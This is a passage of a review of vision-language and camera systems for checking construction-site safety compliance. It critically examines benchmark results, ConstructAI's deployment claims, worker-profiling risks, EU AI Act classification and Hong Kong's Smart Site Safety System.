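The next table gives the results after the last round, without the explanations. The last column is for a model fine-tuned only on human labels.

| Setting | Labels by people | Labels by the model | Saving | Macro F1 | Macro F1, human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1,054 | 2,946 | 73.7% | 0.842 | 0.837 |
| Construction | 1,362 | 2,633 | 65.9% | 0.839 | 0.838 |
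| Warehouse | 1,246 | 2,754 | 68.9% | 0.875 | 0.750 |

The saving is simulated, because people had labelled every image before the experiment began. It also covers only the training pairs. Each setting needed another 1,000 labelled pairs to tune and test the model, and including them lowers the saving for construction to about 53%.

Counting labels probably overstates the time saved as well, because people label the difficult pairs. If a difficult pair took 30 seconds and an easy one took 10, the construction team would save about 39% of the time it spends labeling training data.

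The warehouse result is odd because a model trained partly on its own guesses should not normally beat one trained on human labels by 12 points. The human-labelled run may have gone badly, in which case "as good as full labelling" is a weak standard. The results also do not show how much the careful selection helped, because there is no comparison with a model trained only on 1,362 randomly chosen, human-labelled construction pairs.

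### New scenes but familiar rules

CompliVision's test photographs were absent from the training set, but its test rules were not. Ng and colleagues set aside 100 photographs per setting for testing and paired them with the same five rule sets that they had used in training. The choice of what to hold back determines what a good score would prove:

| Test photographs | Test rules | What a good score would show |
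|---|---|---|
| New | Seen in training | The model recognises familiar violations in new scenes |
| Seen in training | New | The model adjusts its verdict to the text of the rule |
| New | New | The model can do what a site needs when it adds a rule |

The fine-tuned scores belong in the top row. During training, the protective-equipment rules appeared with about 800 construction photographs, always in the same words. The model could therefore use the text only as a category label, as a detector uses "helmet". Replacing each rule set with an arbitrary number and retraining would test this. If the score stayed about the same, the model had not been using the content of the rules.

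Researchers could also use the existing data to test a model on new rules, by leaving the scaffold rules out of training and using them only for testing. The ladder rules would be a poor choice if the training data included the warehouse photographs, because warehouses and construction sites have nearly identical ladder rules.

CompliVision's results for models without fine-tuning give some discouraging evidence about unfamiliar rules. With the best prompt, LLaVA 1.5 averaged 65.9% accuracy over the three settings, while answering "not applicable" every time would have scored about 60%. Fine-tuning on human labels raised accuracy to 87.8%. But LLaVA 1.5 is an old, small model, and newer ones do much better with written rules.

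### One policy in training, five in testing

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a CVPR paper by Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), tests more directly what happens when the rules change, though with harmful images, such as violent or sexual ones, rather than building sites. The researchers used an image editor to turn each unsafe picture into a nearly identical safe one, for example by changing a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the same pictures under five policies, from L1, which allows everything in the set, to L5, which forbids even images of kissing.

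The test is small, and its exact size is unclear. The paper reports both 62 pairs and 128 images, while the L1 scores are consistent with a total of 118 images.

Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. The table shows accuracy for L1, where no image is unsafe, and F1 for the other policies.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
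| None | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on L4 | 62.7% | 14.6% | 41.0% | 73.7% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 84.4% |

Piao and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot generalise across policies. The L1 row shows the largest effect, but it is weak evidence because every correct answer under L1 is "safe", so the model could simply learn to give that answer every time. The effects in the other rows are smaller. Training on L5 raised the L5 score by 14 points and lowered the L1 score by about 7, while the scores for L3 and L4 rose slightly.

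QwenGuard-7B, an existing moderation model fine-tuned on a single set of categories, is better evidence of overfitting. It scored 84.6% on the benchmark that matches its training, compared with 57.1% for the general Qwen2.5-VL. Across the five policies, it scored 32.8%, compared with 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. In one example, the policy allowed historical displays of weapons, but QwenGuard still rejected a picture of a revolver in a museum-like setting. It had also become worse at following instructions. When asked to count cars and reply with one letter, it wrote a safety assessment of the street.

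The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning. The model receives an image and a policy, writes an answer, and earns a reward if its verdict matches the human label under that policy. In the full version, the model first learns to describe harmful content in about 100,000 images, without classifying any of it.

A model trained with reinforcement learning on QwenGuard's training data scored 45.6% across the five policies, much better than QwenGuard but still below the base model, which had no extra training. Adding edited pairs to the training data raised the score to 49.4%. That is less than one point above the base model, and with so few images the gap could easily be chance. The remedy avoids most of the damage from fine-tuning but shows little sign of teaching a model to follow a new policy.

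The damage may be smaller on building sites, where new rules seldom contradict common sense the way L1 and L5 do. But the likely cause is also present in site models. AVA-VLM was trained on one PPE rule, and CompliVision's models were given each rule set in only one wording, so none of them had to learn what happens when a clause changes.

### Clip2Safety: the workplace first, then the equipment

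A site can also keep the list of required equipment outside the model that checks the image. *Vision Language Model for Interpretable and Fine-Grained Detection of Safety Compliance* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Clip2Safety, which does this for six kinds of workplace, including building sites, hospitals and seafood factories. A captioning model identifies the workplace, and GPT-4o then lists five items people should wear there, with a colour, material and protective function for each.

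Next, a detector crops each person from the image. CLIP, the image encoder Orooje and colleagues also used, compares the crop with phrases such as "a person wearing gloves", and the item counts as worn if the match is close enough. The system then crops the item itself and checks its attributes the same way, for example whether boots look waterproof.

As tested, Clip2Safety checks for the items GPT-4o lists as suitable for a workplace, which may differ from what the law and the site's policy require. A site could add a rule without any model training by replacing this list with its own, provided CLIP recognises the item. But one list per workplace cannot express a rule that depends on the task, such as eye protection for grinding.

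| Accuracy | Clip2Safety | LLaVA-1.6 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Item worn | 76.8% | 91.2% |
| Colour | 76.9% | 48.4% |
| Material | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| Protective function | 65.8% | 78.8% |
| Average | 70.2% | 70.1% |

Clip2Safety's average lead in accuracy, which Chen and colleagues describe as an improvement, is 0.1 points, or 2.2 if GPT-4o makes the final decisions. It is 14 points behind on the most important question, whether the worker is wearing the item at all. Its main advantage is speed. It is about 86 times as fast as LLaVA-1.6 based on the average times in the paper, though the figure in the abstract is two hundred.

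Clip2Safety is weakest at identifying protective function. When one item has a given function and another lacks it, Clip2Safety scores the right one higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An item's protective function often isn't visible from the outside, as with a helmet's electrical class.

### Turning a written rule into code

Rules with exceptions may be easier to apply when split into parts. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARDEN, a system that uses a language model to break a rule into simple visual checks joined by "and", "or" and "not". One example is a New York City rule against narrowing an exit route. In simplified form, the program reports a violation if there is an obstruction, it is inside the corridor, and it is not a permitted projection. Detectors, a text reader and a depth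 estimator help answer each check, and the program combines the answers. The federal helmet test, with its conditions on danger, protection and exemption, has the same structure.

On the New York rules, Google's Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 78.6% when given only the rule text and 86.4% as part of GUARDEN. Among larger models given only the text, Kimi K2.6 scored 83.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.3%. None of them had trained on the benchmark. In a separate comparison, Gemma scored 89.1% after fine-tuning on the construction images, while GUARDEN scored 91.1% without training.

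This is the best evidence so far that a model can apply a written site rule without retraining. However, image generators made the pictures from the city's written violation records, so the violations are probably easier to see than on a real site. About three-quarters of the pictures concern the protection of pedestrians and the public, not workers' equipment.

Complicated wording still lowers accuracy. When Gemma received only the text, its F1 fell from 78.5% on the simplest third of the construction rules to 67.7% on the most complex third, while GUARDEN's fell only from 84.7% to 83.5%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of complexity, because Kim, Kwack and colleagues set the weights in their complexity score to match where the tested methods lost accuracy. Even so, it suggests that CompliVision made its task easier by removing exceptions.

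### Changing one clause

The most direct test would keep the photographs fixed, change one clause of the rule and count how many verdicts change correctly. Nobody seems to have published such a test for workplace safety. In the closest case, GUARDEN judged a single casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot under two versions of the British advertising code. The older version banned gambling advertisements that appealed more to under-18s than to adults. The 2022 version bans any with strong appeal to under-18s, regardless of their appeal to adults. GUARDEN's verdict changed from compliant to violation, in line with the regulator's rulings.

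*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses a similar method on a larger scale, with 57 pairs of inputs. Both inputs in a pair use the same image, but their prompts differ by one word, which reverses the correct safety label. However, that word is in the user's request, not in a rule.

For building sites, a test could start from the PPE rule in ConstructionSite 10k, which requires high-visibility vests only at night, and change it to require them at all times. Suppose the test uses 200 daytime photographs:

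| Worker in the photograph | Number | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet, no vest | 100 | Complies | Violates |
| Helmet and vest | 50 | Complies | Complies |
| No helmet | 50 | Violates | Violates |

A model that has learned to require vests everywhere, regardless of the clause, gets 100 photographs right under the old rule and all 200 under the new one. Its average accuracy is 75%, but it changes none of the 100 verdicts that should change. A change should count as correct only if the model is right both before and after it. For the other 100 photographs, any change is an error.

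The test also needs a reworded rule with the same meaning, which should not change the model's answers. Ng and colleagues found that replacing "according to" with "against" in the instruction raised LLaVA's accuracy from 39.1% to 46.5%, and Sahraoui's small models were also sensitive to wording. Some changes should relax the rule, because a model might otherwise do well by reporting more violations whenever a rule gets longer. Asking the model separately whether each worker has a vest would also help, because if it cannot tell, the problem is in how it reads the image rather than the rule.

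Annotators could record the facts in each photograph once, such as daylight, helmet and vest, and a few lines of code could then work out the correct verdict under each version of the rule.

If a model changed 80 of the 100 verdicts correctly, its true rate for this clause would plausibly lie between 71% and 87%. That result would be little guide to its rate for other clauses, so testing 20 different changes on 50 photographs each would be more informative than testing one change on 1,000. The changes should include new equipment, exempt areas and different distances. For instance, lowering the harness threshold from three metres to two would test both whether the model has read the number and whether it can estimate height.

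## ConstructAI: results reported from building sites in China

A model that applies a written rule correctly protects people only if someone acts on its alerts. Researchers have mostly tested site models on stored images, so their scores don't measure what happens after an alert. In *ConstructAI*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a system used on building and power-grid sites in China since early 2024. They report that workers and managers corrected far more violations, repeated fewer of them and had fewer accidents.

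### From helmet camera to closed case

The system handles a violation in five steps:

1. Helmet cameras, fixed cameras and drones record the site. Software tags each video with a worker's identity number, the task and the time.
2. Small detectors on computers at the site look for the most urgent dangers, such as someone climbing without a harness, and send what they find to the cloud.
3. A larger model in the cloud receives the video and the text of a safety rule. It explains any violation in words and marks the exact pixels involved.
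4. The system writes a report with the project, the people involved, the type of hazard, the risk level, the regulation and the correction required. A manager becomes responsible for the case, and the worker gets a short message on a helmet display or phone, sometimes with a training video.
5. After the correction, the system checks new video or a photograph and closes the case if the hazard has gone.

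The cloud model joins a vision-language model to SAM 2, a model from Meta that outlines objects in video. When the language part has worked out what to look for, it produces a special token that tells SAM 2 what to outline. Training reduces the sum of a text loss and a mask loss, and half of the mask loss is the Dice loss:

Dice loss = 1 − 2 × (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in the predicted mask + pixels in the true mask)

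This matters for small objects. If a harness clip covers 100 pixels of a million-pixel frame, a model that outlines nothing classifies 99.99% of the pixels correctly, but its Dice loss is 1, the worst possible value.

Helmet cameras record hands, tools and plugs that a camera on a mast would miss. They are poorly placed to check whether workers are wearing their own helmets, because the cameras face outwards and keep filming their surroundings after the helmets come off. Fixed cameras and colleagues' helmet cameras have to check this.

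Zhang and colleagues tested the model on their own benchmark, Ref-Construct, which requires it to outline the worker or machine that a sentence describes. After fine-tuning, its outlines overlapped the reference outlines by an average of 58.3% (IoU). The best older method scored 11.4%, but it had not been fine-tuned on these videos. The AI model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the descriptions and a Qwen2 model checked them. The team discarded any on which the two disagreed, which probably removed some of the harder scenes. DeepSeek-R1 was released as a text-only model, so the paper's account of how it described images must be incomplete or mistaken.

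A system can outline objects accurately and still misjudge whether a rule was broken. The benchmark does not measure precision or recall for violations, and it does not test rules that were absent from training. Zhang and colleagues also do not report a false-alert rate from the sites.

### The reported results

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations recorded | 929 | 1,200 |
| Violations recorded as corrected | 21 (2.3%) | 910 (75.8%) |
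| Average length of a violation | about 60 minutes | about 5 minutes |
| Average delay before correction | about 340 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Repeat violations | not given | down 45% |
| Incidents per 1,000 worker-hours | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Yearly safety-related costs | about $1.4 million | about $0.9 million |
| Yearly hours spent on inspection | about 12,000 | about 4,800 |
| Regulatory audits passed | 72% | 95% |

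These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues do not say how long either period lasted, which sites it covered or how many hours people worked. The video totals give only a rough hint of the duration. The system collects hundreds of hours of video a day and has analysed over 28,000 hours, which would take 140 days if it analysed 200 hours a day.

The meaning of "before" is unclear because the paper describes its figure of 929 violations in two ways that cannot both be true of the same cases. In the introduction, the system recorded them during one phase of deployment, involving 168 workers in Suzhou, Shenzhen and Changzhou, and each supposedly came with video evidence and confirmation of a correction. In the results, 929 is the total under traditional inspection, and only 21 were corrected.

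The cameras may already have been running in the "before" period, with the procedure for assigning and closing cases added later. That would make the rise in corrections easier to believe, but the rise would measure the effect of following up alerts rather than of replacing inspectors with cameras.

The reported change in response time also differs between the paper's abstract and introduction. In the abstract, delays fall from hours to minutes, while in the introduction, response times fall from six hours to under 10 seconds. The six hours are the old delay before correction, but the 10 seconds are the new delay between detection and alert. The delay before correction fell from about 340 minutes to about 15, a 96% reduction.

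### Why a correction may only be a better record

Under traditional inspection, a supervisor might shout to a bareheaded worker, who puts the helmet back on, but the correction goes unrecorded if nobody fills in a form. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2.3% recorded correction rate to poor traceability and accountability. If supervisors actually got 650 of the 929 violations corrected but documented only 21, the true rate would have risen only modestly, from 70% to about 76%, while the recorded rate rose 33-fold.

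Average times also fell after deployment. Violations had lasted about an hour and taken 340 minutes to correct; afterwards they lasted 5 minutes and took 15 to correct. A violation cannot normally end before it is corrected, so "correction" probably means the moment when someone closed the case. The averages for duration and correction time may also cover different cases, since an uncorrected violation has no correction time. If so, the 340-minute average comes from just 21 cases, and the 15-minute average leaves out the 290 violations that were still open.

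False alerts could also raise the correction rate, so a system with more of them could appear to get better results. If the system wrongly reports a missing helmet, the next clear video shows the worker wearing one, and the case closes as corrected. If 300 of the 1,200 reports were false and all of them closed this way, there would be 610 corrections among 900 real violations, or 68%.

The fall in the length of violations may come partly from better detection. Suppose nine violations in ten last two minutes and the tenth lasts an hour. An inspector who checks at random moments mostly sees the long ones, so the inspector's recorded violations average 47 minutes. A camera that catches every violation records an average of 8 minutes, even if nobody on the site has changed their behaviour.

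More detection also explains why recorded violations can rise while a site gets safer. Zhang and colleagues treat the increase from 929 to 1,200 as a sign of better coverage, but elsewhere they write that the system reduced violations by over 40%. The two claims would be consistent if the reduction referred to violations per covered site. Coverage rose from about 40% of sites to over 90%, so if the total number of sites and the length of the periods stayed the same, violations per covered site fell by about 43%. This figure may match the reported reduction by coincidence, and the calculation assumes that cameras and inspectors detect violations equally well.

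Audits are the only measure judged by outsiders, which makes the rise from 72% to 95% interesting. But auditors often examine records, and the system produces complete ones, so better records may explain part of the rise. The cost figures would be more persuasive if Zhang and colleagues stated whether the $0.9 million includes the cameras and computing, and whether the 4,800 inspection hours include time spent reviewing alerts.

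### Repeat violations and injuries

The 45% fall in repeat violations has no published starting figure, but the 929 cases and 168 workers allow a rough estimate. If each case involved one worker, the average was 5.5 violations per worker, and at least 761 cases were not a worker's first violation. But "repeat" might mean breaking the same rule again, or doing so within a week, which would give a much lower number.

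The number of repeat violations depends heavily on the length of the period. A worker who breaks a rule once a week has 11 repeat violations in 12 weeks and 5 in six weeks, a fall of 55% with no change in habits. Turnover also lowers the count, because a worker who leaves after two weeks has little time to repeat a violation. If managers gave extra attention to the workers with the most violations, some of those workers would have improved without it, because an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

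The weakest figure is the 36% fall in minor injuries given in the introduction, because the results contain no count of injuries. They list a 35% fall in "incidents" and a 36% fall in costs, so the introduction's percentage may have come from the wrong row.

The incident rate is also implausibly high for injuries alone. Full-time work is about 2,000 hours a year, so 5.7 incidents per 1,000 hours would mean about 11 per worker per year, and about 7 after deployment. Either "incidents" includes near misses and other small events, or the unit is wrong. If near misses count, the rate depends heavily on whether people report them, and workers who expect a camera record to be used against them may report fewer.

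Readers also can't tell how much of the fall was due to chance without knowing the number of incidents. If the rates come from 20 incidents before and 13 after, over equal working hours, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. With 200 and 130 incidents, it almost never would. Even then, something other than ConstructAI could have caused the fall. Risks change as sites move from structural work at height to indoor fitting-out, and ConstructAI was introduced together with new training videos.

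Some of the rise in corrections is probably real, since a manager who receives a specific case with a picture and a deadline seems more likely to act than one who receives a verbal complaint. But the figures cannot show how large the benefit was. The evaluation was also not independent. Zhang and colleagues built the system they evaluated, and one of them works at Huafeng Technology in Nanjing, the location of one of the paper's two case studies, where the system flagged a power tool that was not fully unplugged.

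### Evidence from outside the development team

There is little outside evidence on camera alerts in daily use compared with the evidence on detectors. The National Safety Council, an independent American non-profit, published a case study of the metals company Service Center Metals and its supplier Matroid.

The company connected its existing loading-bay cameras to a detector trained to spot damaged, under-inflated or missing safety airbags. When the system detects a problem, it sends the safety team and the shift supervisor a series of alerts to stop work. To avoid needless alerts, it sends them only when a truck is in the bay.

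This design is sensible, and the truck condition shows how a simple rule check can remove unnecessary alerts. But the case study is limited evidence about building sites, because the cameras check equipment in one fixed place rather than the behaviour of workers who move around. It also presents a joint effort by the company and its supplier, and covers a single loading bay with no comparison group.

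ConstructAI's 40 or more sites would be enough for a much better test. The contractor could install cameras everywhere with the alerts off, then switch the alerts on site by site in a random order. The same cameras and model would record violations with and without alerts, so improved detection would not be mistaken for a change in workers' behaviour. Reviewers who did not know which sites had alerts could label a random sample of the video. While alerts were off, the contractor would still need to warn anyone in immediate danger, such as a worker climbing without a harness.

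### What a claim of 95% accuracy leaves open

Commercial suppliers tend to advertise accuracy rather than outcomes. DroneDeploy, an American company, sells Safety AI, which uses vision-language models to look for OSHA violations in images that construction teams already collect. NYU's *How generative AI could help make construction sites safer* reports 95% accuracy on hundreds of sites. IronPros' *DroneDeploy's Safety AI Detects OSHA Risks on Construction Sites*, a product listing, goes further and describes a system that detects "all visible" OSHA risks, ranks them by severity and informs the safety team. Safety AI combines DroneDeploy's own AI with models from Google and OpenAI.

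Neither description gives a test set or defines accuracy, and the 95% could mean several things:

| Possible meaning | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|
| 95% of all images judged correctly | Almost everything, if few images show a violation |
| 95% of alerts are real (precision) | How many violations the system misses |
| 95% of violations found (recall) | How many false alerts the safety team receives |

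Chen Feng, a researcher at NYU, called the 95% figure encouraging but asked how to fix the remaining 5%, noting that these models still struggle with spatial reasoning and unusual cases. The 5% is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. "OSHA violation" also needs a definition, since a photograph alone often cannot establish that a violation occurred.

The claim could be accurate for whatever DroneDeploy measured, since the much lower scores on SafeBuild-Bench came from deliberately difficult images. A contractor could learn more by testing the product on a few hundred of its own images, labeled by its safety officers, and asking for precision and recall for each rule.

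Zhang and colleagues report outcomes for ConstructAI but not how accurate its alerts are, whereas the published claim for Safety AI covers only accuracy.

### When a wrong alert has a name on it

A false alert about an open edge sends a supervisor on a short walk, but one about a named worker can stay in a file. ConstructAI's reports list the people involved, and Sriram and colleagues produce a safety report for each worker, with time-stamped evidence and the relevant OSHA standard. viAct, which sells monitoring software for building sites, describes AI systems that use repeated violations to build profiles of "high-risk workers" and help managers decide who needs training and oversight.

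The more reports a worker has on record, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If one report in ten is false and errors are independent, a worker with five reports has a 41% chance of having at least one false report.

Errors are also spread unevenly among workers. Suppose two equally careful workers each attract one false alert for every 40 hours on camera. One works in full view, and the other spends three-quarters of the time indoors, out of sight. After four 40-hour weeks, the first has about four false violations and the second has one. A profile that labels anyone with three violations as high-risk would flag only the first worker, although the two differ only in where they work. A worker who wears an unusual helmet or usually works behind scaffold poles could also repeatedly be flagged by mistake for the same reason.

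The system can also detect a real violation but attribute it to the wrong worker. ConstructAI tags each helmet video with the identity of the worker wearing the camera, but the camera mostly films other people. If it records a colleague without a harness, the video is tagged with the wearer's identity, not the colleague's. A borrowed helmet still carries its usual owner's number. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the system matches a violation to the worker who committed it. They write that they anonymise video before storing it in the cloud, but the anonymisation cannot be complete if the system later links violations to individual workers.

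An article from the American Society of Safety Professionals describes workers on one site asking what would happen if a 360-degree camera caught them making a mistake. The safety professional who fields these questions recommends talking with workers to remove the fear. This would probably work better alongside a few firm rules. A person could check the video before anyone attaches a name to it, the worker could see the clip and dispute it, and the company could delete false reports instead of marking them "corrected". Many hazards can be reported without a name, because the supervisor only needs to know the location, such as where a guardrail is missing.

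### When EU law treats site cameras as high-risk

In the European Union, how an employer uses these records affects which duties apply. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra requirements on "high-risk" uses, which include monitoring or evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count compliance with workplace rules as behaviour and give risk profiling of employees as an example. On that reading, they would cover nearly every helmet camera. But they exclude systems that employers use "purely and exclusively for medical and safety reasons". The table applies the draft to some uses on a building site.

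| Use | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Telling a supervisor about an unguarded edge, without names | No |
| Warning only the worker concerned, to help with the task | No |
| Counting each worker's violations for appraisals or dismissals | Yes |
| Giving the better-paid jobs to workers with fewer violations | Yes |
| Profiling "high-risk workers" to choose who gets safety training | Unclear |

The same cameras and model could appear in every row. A contractor that installs them for safety alone may therefore move into the high-risk category when its personnel department starts to use the records. Having a manager sign the dismissal would not avoid this, because the draft also covers decisions in which a person relies heavily on the system's output. The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people.

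ConstructAI would be a difficult case under the EU AI Act because it combines safety alerts with a compliance record and training reports for each worker. Its Chinese origin would not exempt it if the developers sold it in Europe, because the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

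All of this could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy (2026), which sells compliance software, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

An amending law signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set 2 December 2027 as the date from which the requirements for high-risk uses of this kind apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October, lists late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

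Systems already in use by then must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private contractor that starts using cameras in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Site models need frequent retraining, so this exemption may depend on whether a new rule or a new detector counts as a significant change.

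Once the requirements apply, Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The 2026 amendments did not change this duty. The duty does not cover systems used only for safety, but EU data-protection law separately requires employers to tell people when they collect identifiable video of them. If an employer dismisses someone largely because of a high-risk system's output, Article 86 lets that person ask for a clear explanation of the system's role.

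## Hong Kong's Smart Site Safety System: cameras required by government

Hong Kong requires contractors on larger projects to install electronic safety monitoring under a policy called the Smart Site Safety System (4S). *Government's Regulation of Occupational Safety and Health in Construction Industry* (2025), a report by the Office of The Ombudsman, the city's watchdog for public administration, describes the system's three parts: devices on site, such as sensors and alarms; a network that carries their data; and a central platform that analyses the data and sends alerts.

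AI cameras are only one part of 4S. *Practical Approaches to Smart Site Safety System (4S) Adoption*, the Hong Kong Institution of Engineers' guide for project teams, covers ten components, including heart-rate monitors, electronic locks, gas detectors, digital work permits and virtual-reality training. Some of these detect dangers that cameras cannot, such as a lack of oxygen in a tunnel. If 4S makes a site safer, the cameras may therefore have contributed little to the improvement.

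The Construction Industry Council's *Application Guide for Smart Site Safety System (4S) Labelling Scheme* (2024) lists sample packages of devices for 16 kinds of work. It recommends AI cameras for 13, including tunnels and tower blocks, makes them optional for footbridges, and omits them for laying drains and stabilising slopes.

### From eight contracts to a plan for all public works

The Development Bureau, the government department in charge of public works, began piloting 4S in 2020, with eight contracts in the first phase. In February 2023 it made 4S compulsory for public works contracts above HK$30 million (about US$3.8 million). The bureau's *Score Card for Assessment of Site Safety Performance* (2023), a memo from the same month, made how well contractors adopt and maintain 4S part of their rating by departments.

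The Housing Authority, which builds public housing, set the same threshold for its own contracts in December 2023, according to a safety seminar talk, *Update of Smart Site Safety System (4S)* (Lau, 2024). In May 2024 the Development Bureau and the Construction Industry Council launched a labelling scheme, in which sites that pass an assessment display a label for a year. By early March 2025, 521 sites had a label.

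Private projects face narrower requirements. Since July 2024, the Buildings Department has required two alert systems, one for mobile machinery and one for tower cranes, when it approves plans for the main structure of projects costing more than HK$30 million. The department's *Extension of Adopting Smart Site Safety System for Qualified Supervision* (2025) extended the requirement from July 2025 to all types of building works, including demolition and foundations. Contractors may use any suitable sensors, so neither system has to include a camera, and the department does not require a central platform or recordings.

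The latest steps came in summer 2026. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Construction Safety Week 2026 promotes site safety* (2026), the Development Bureau added three types of device to its public works rules in July. Public broadcaster RTHK's *Hong Kong to enforce smart safety systems on sites* (2026) reports that officials pledged in August to require the system on all public works. Neither account gives a starting date.

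### Where the cameras go and who gets the alerts

The engineers' guide recommends fixed cameras for areas that stay dangerous, and steerable cameras with zoom where supervisors need to look around. Other cameras should cover vehicle routes, loading bays, scaffold fronts and lifting zones. Cameras around a tower crane should cover where loads land, the hook's path and the high-risk floors. An excavator should carry one 360-degree camera or at least four ordinary ones, linked to an on-board computer that recognises people.

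The guide sorts alerts into three levels:

| Level | Example from an AI camera | Example near a tower crane | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Missing helmet | Worker within 10 metres of the hook | Message to the platform; coaching if it happens again |
| Warning | Worker near moving machinery | Worker within 7 metres while the hook is active | Siren, message to the safety officer, immediate check |
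| Emergency | Worker beneath a suspended load | Worker within 3 metres of a moving load | Louder alarm, machine halted if feasible, someone goes to the spot |

Under this scheme, a missing helmet alone triggers only a reminder, which makes sense if the worker is nowhere near a hazard. The Housing Authority's contracts are stricter. According to Lau, they require an alarm of at least 100 decibels and a flashing light whenever the AI identifies an unsafe act, including a missing helmet. Workers who hear that alarm for every missing helmet may pay less attention to it when a load is coming down.

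The size of the zones also affects how often alarms sound. A circle with a 10-metre radius has about twice the area of one with a 7-metre radius, and on a cramped site much of the crew may work inside the larger circle all day. The Buildings Department normally expects a crane's danger zone to extend at least 7 metres from the hook, but it lets contractors on narrow sites adjust this after a risk assessment.

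In the system Lau described, the crane alarm sounds only when someone is in the zone and the load is below a set height above the landing area. The minimum setting is 3 metres. At that setting, a worker standing under a load 10 metres up would get no warning.

### Reducing false alarms

The engineers recommend checking footage from AI cameras in two stages. A small model on site checks for missing equipment and people in the wrong place. A vision-language model in the cloud then reviews the high-risk or ambiguous cases, using Hong Kong's safety regulations and the project's work plans.

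This second check is probably too slow to stop a siren from sounding for a false alarm. Housing Authority contracts require an alert within one second of detection, but the system built by Adil and colleagues took 2.4 seconds per image, and the one built by Orooje and colleagues took 3.6. The check could still keep a false alarm off a supervisor's phone or out of a worker's record.

Under the guide's "assist-not-autostop" policy, only authorised safety officers may stop work or begin disciplinary action, although the guide also suggests halting a machine in an emergency. Officers record false alarms and add confirmed images to a library for further training.

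The guide recommends weekly tuning during a trial and monthly retraining afterwards. That would help the model keep up with a changing site, but fully retesting 12 rules on 20 sites every month would take a contractor an estimated 547 hours each time, which is more than three people's full-time work.

The guide's example targets for a trial are a detection accuracy of at least 90% and a false-alarm rate below 5%. The false-alarm rate could mean either the share of compliant observations wrongly flagged or the share of alerts that are false. The second reading is far stricter, because on a site where violations are rare, a system that wrongly flags fewer than 5% of compliant observations could still produce mostly false alerts.

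### A duty to install, with few standards for accuracy

Most of the rules specify what a contractor must install and what area it must cover, rather than how often it must be right.

| Sites | Main requirement | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Housing Authority contracts | 13 kinds of equipment or system, including AI monitoring | 90% on average for AI; 90% for alerts from sensors |
| Private projects above HK$30 million | Two alert systems covering set danger zones | None given |
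| Sites with a 4S label | Devices that suit the site's risks, properly installed and working | None given |
| Other public works above HK$30 million | 4S | Unclear from the published guidance |

The important gap is in the last row. The Housing Authority's terms match the Development Bureau's on the size of danger zones and how much video to keep, so the bureau's rules may well contain the same 90% figure. But the engineers' guide, which refers to those rules throughout, gives 90% only as an example.

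Even the Housing Authority's figure is a loose standard. Lau did not define accuracy, so a system that never raised an alert might pass on a site with few violations. The target is also an average over all unsafe acts. If ten kinds count equally, a system could score 95% on nine of them and only 45% on harness checks and still meet the 90% target. The contracts do require a plan for improving the AI within four weeks, which allows for the possibility that it may not be good enough at first.

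Assessors for the labelling scheme visit the site and may return without notice. They check whether the devices work but do not measure how many violations the devices miss. On private sites, a junior supervisor must check the alert systems every day and a more senior one every week. A contractor who ignores the duty faces a fine of up to HK$150,000 and a year in prison.

Those daily checks could easily measure accuracy as well. If a supervisor stepped into the danger zone of each of ten machines on 25 days in a month and recorded whether the alarm sounded, the site would have 250 tests. A result of 90% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. It would probably overstate the system's accuracy in normal work, since a supervisor standing upright in a clean vest is easier to detect than someone crouching behind a bucket.

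Such records would need spot checks. The Ombudsman's investigators found signed certificates for scaffolds that gave a future date as the date of inspection.

### What the Ombudsman found

In a report completed in March 2025, the Ombudsman concluded that 4S had contributed to better safety on public works. The evidence was a Development Bureau table on contracts above HK$30 million. Of the 285 contracts awarded from 2019 to 2023, 236 had adopted 4S. Most of the others had finished or nearly finished when the requirement began.

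| Year of contract | Sites with 4S | Sites with an injury at any time | Sites with an injury after full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| 2020 | 49 | 26 | 6 |
| 2021 | 60 | 27 | 2 |
| 2022 | 57 | 5 | 2 |
| 2023 | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 236 | 78 | 14 |

The Ombudsman describes this as a drop from 78 sites to 14, but the 78 include the 14. The table also does not give the time each site spent with and without 4S, and contracts from 2019 could have run for years before the duty began in 2023.

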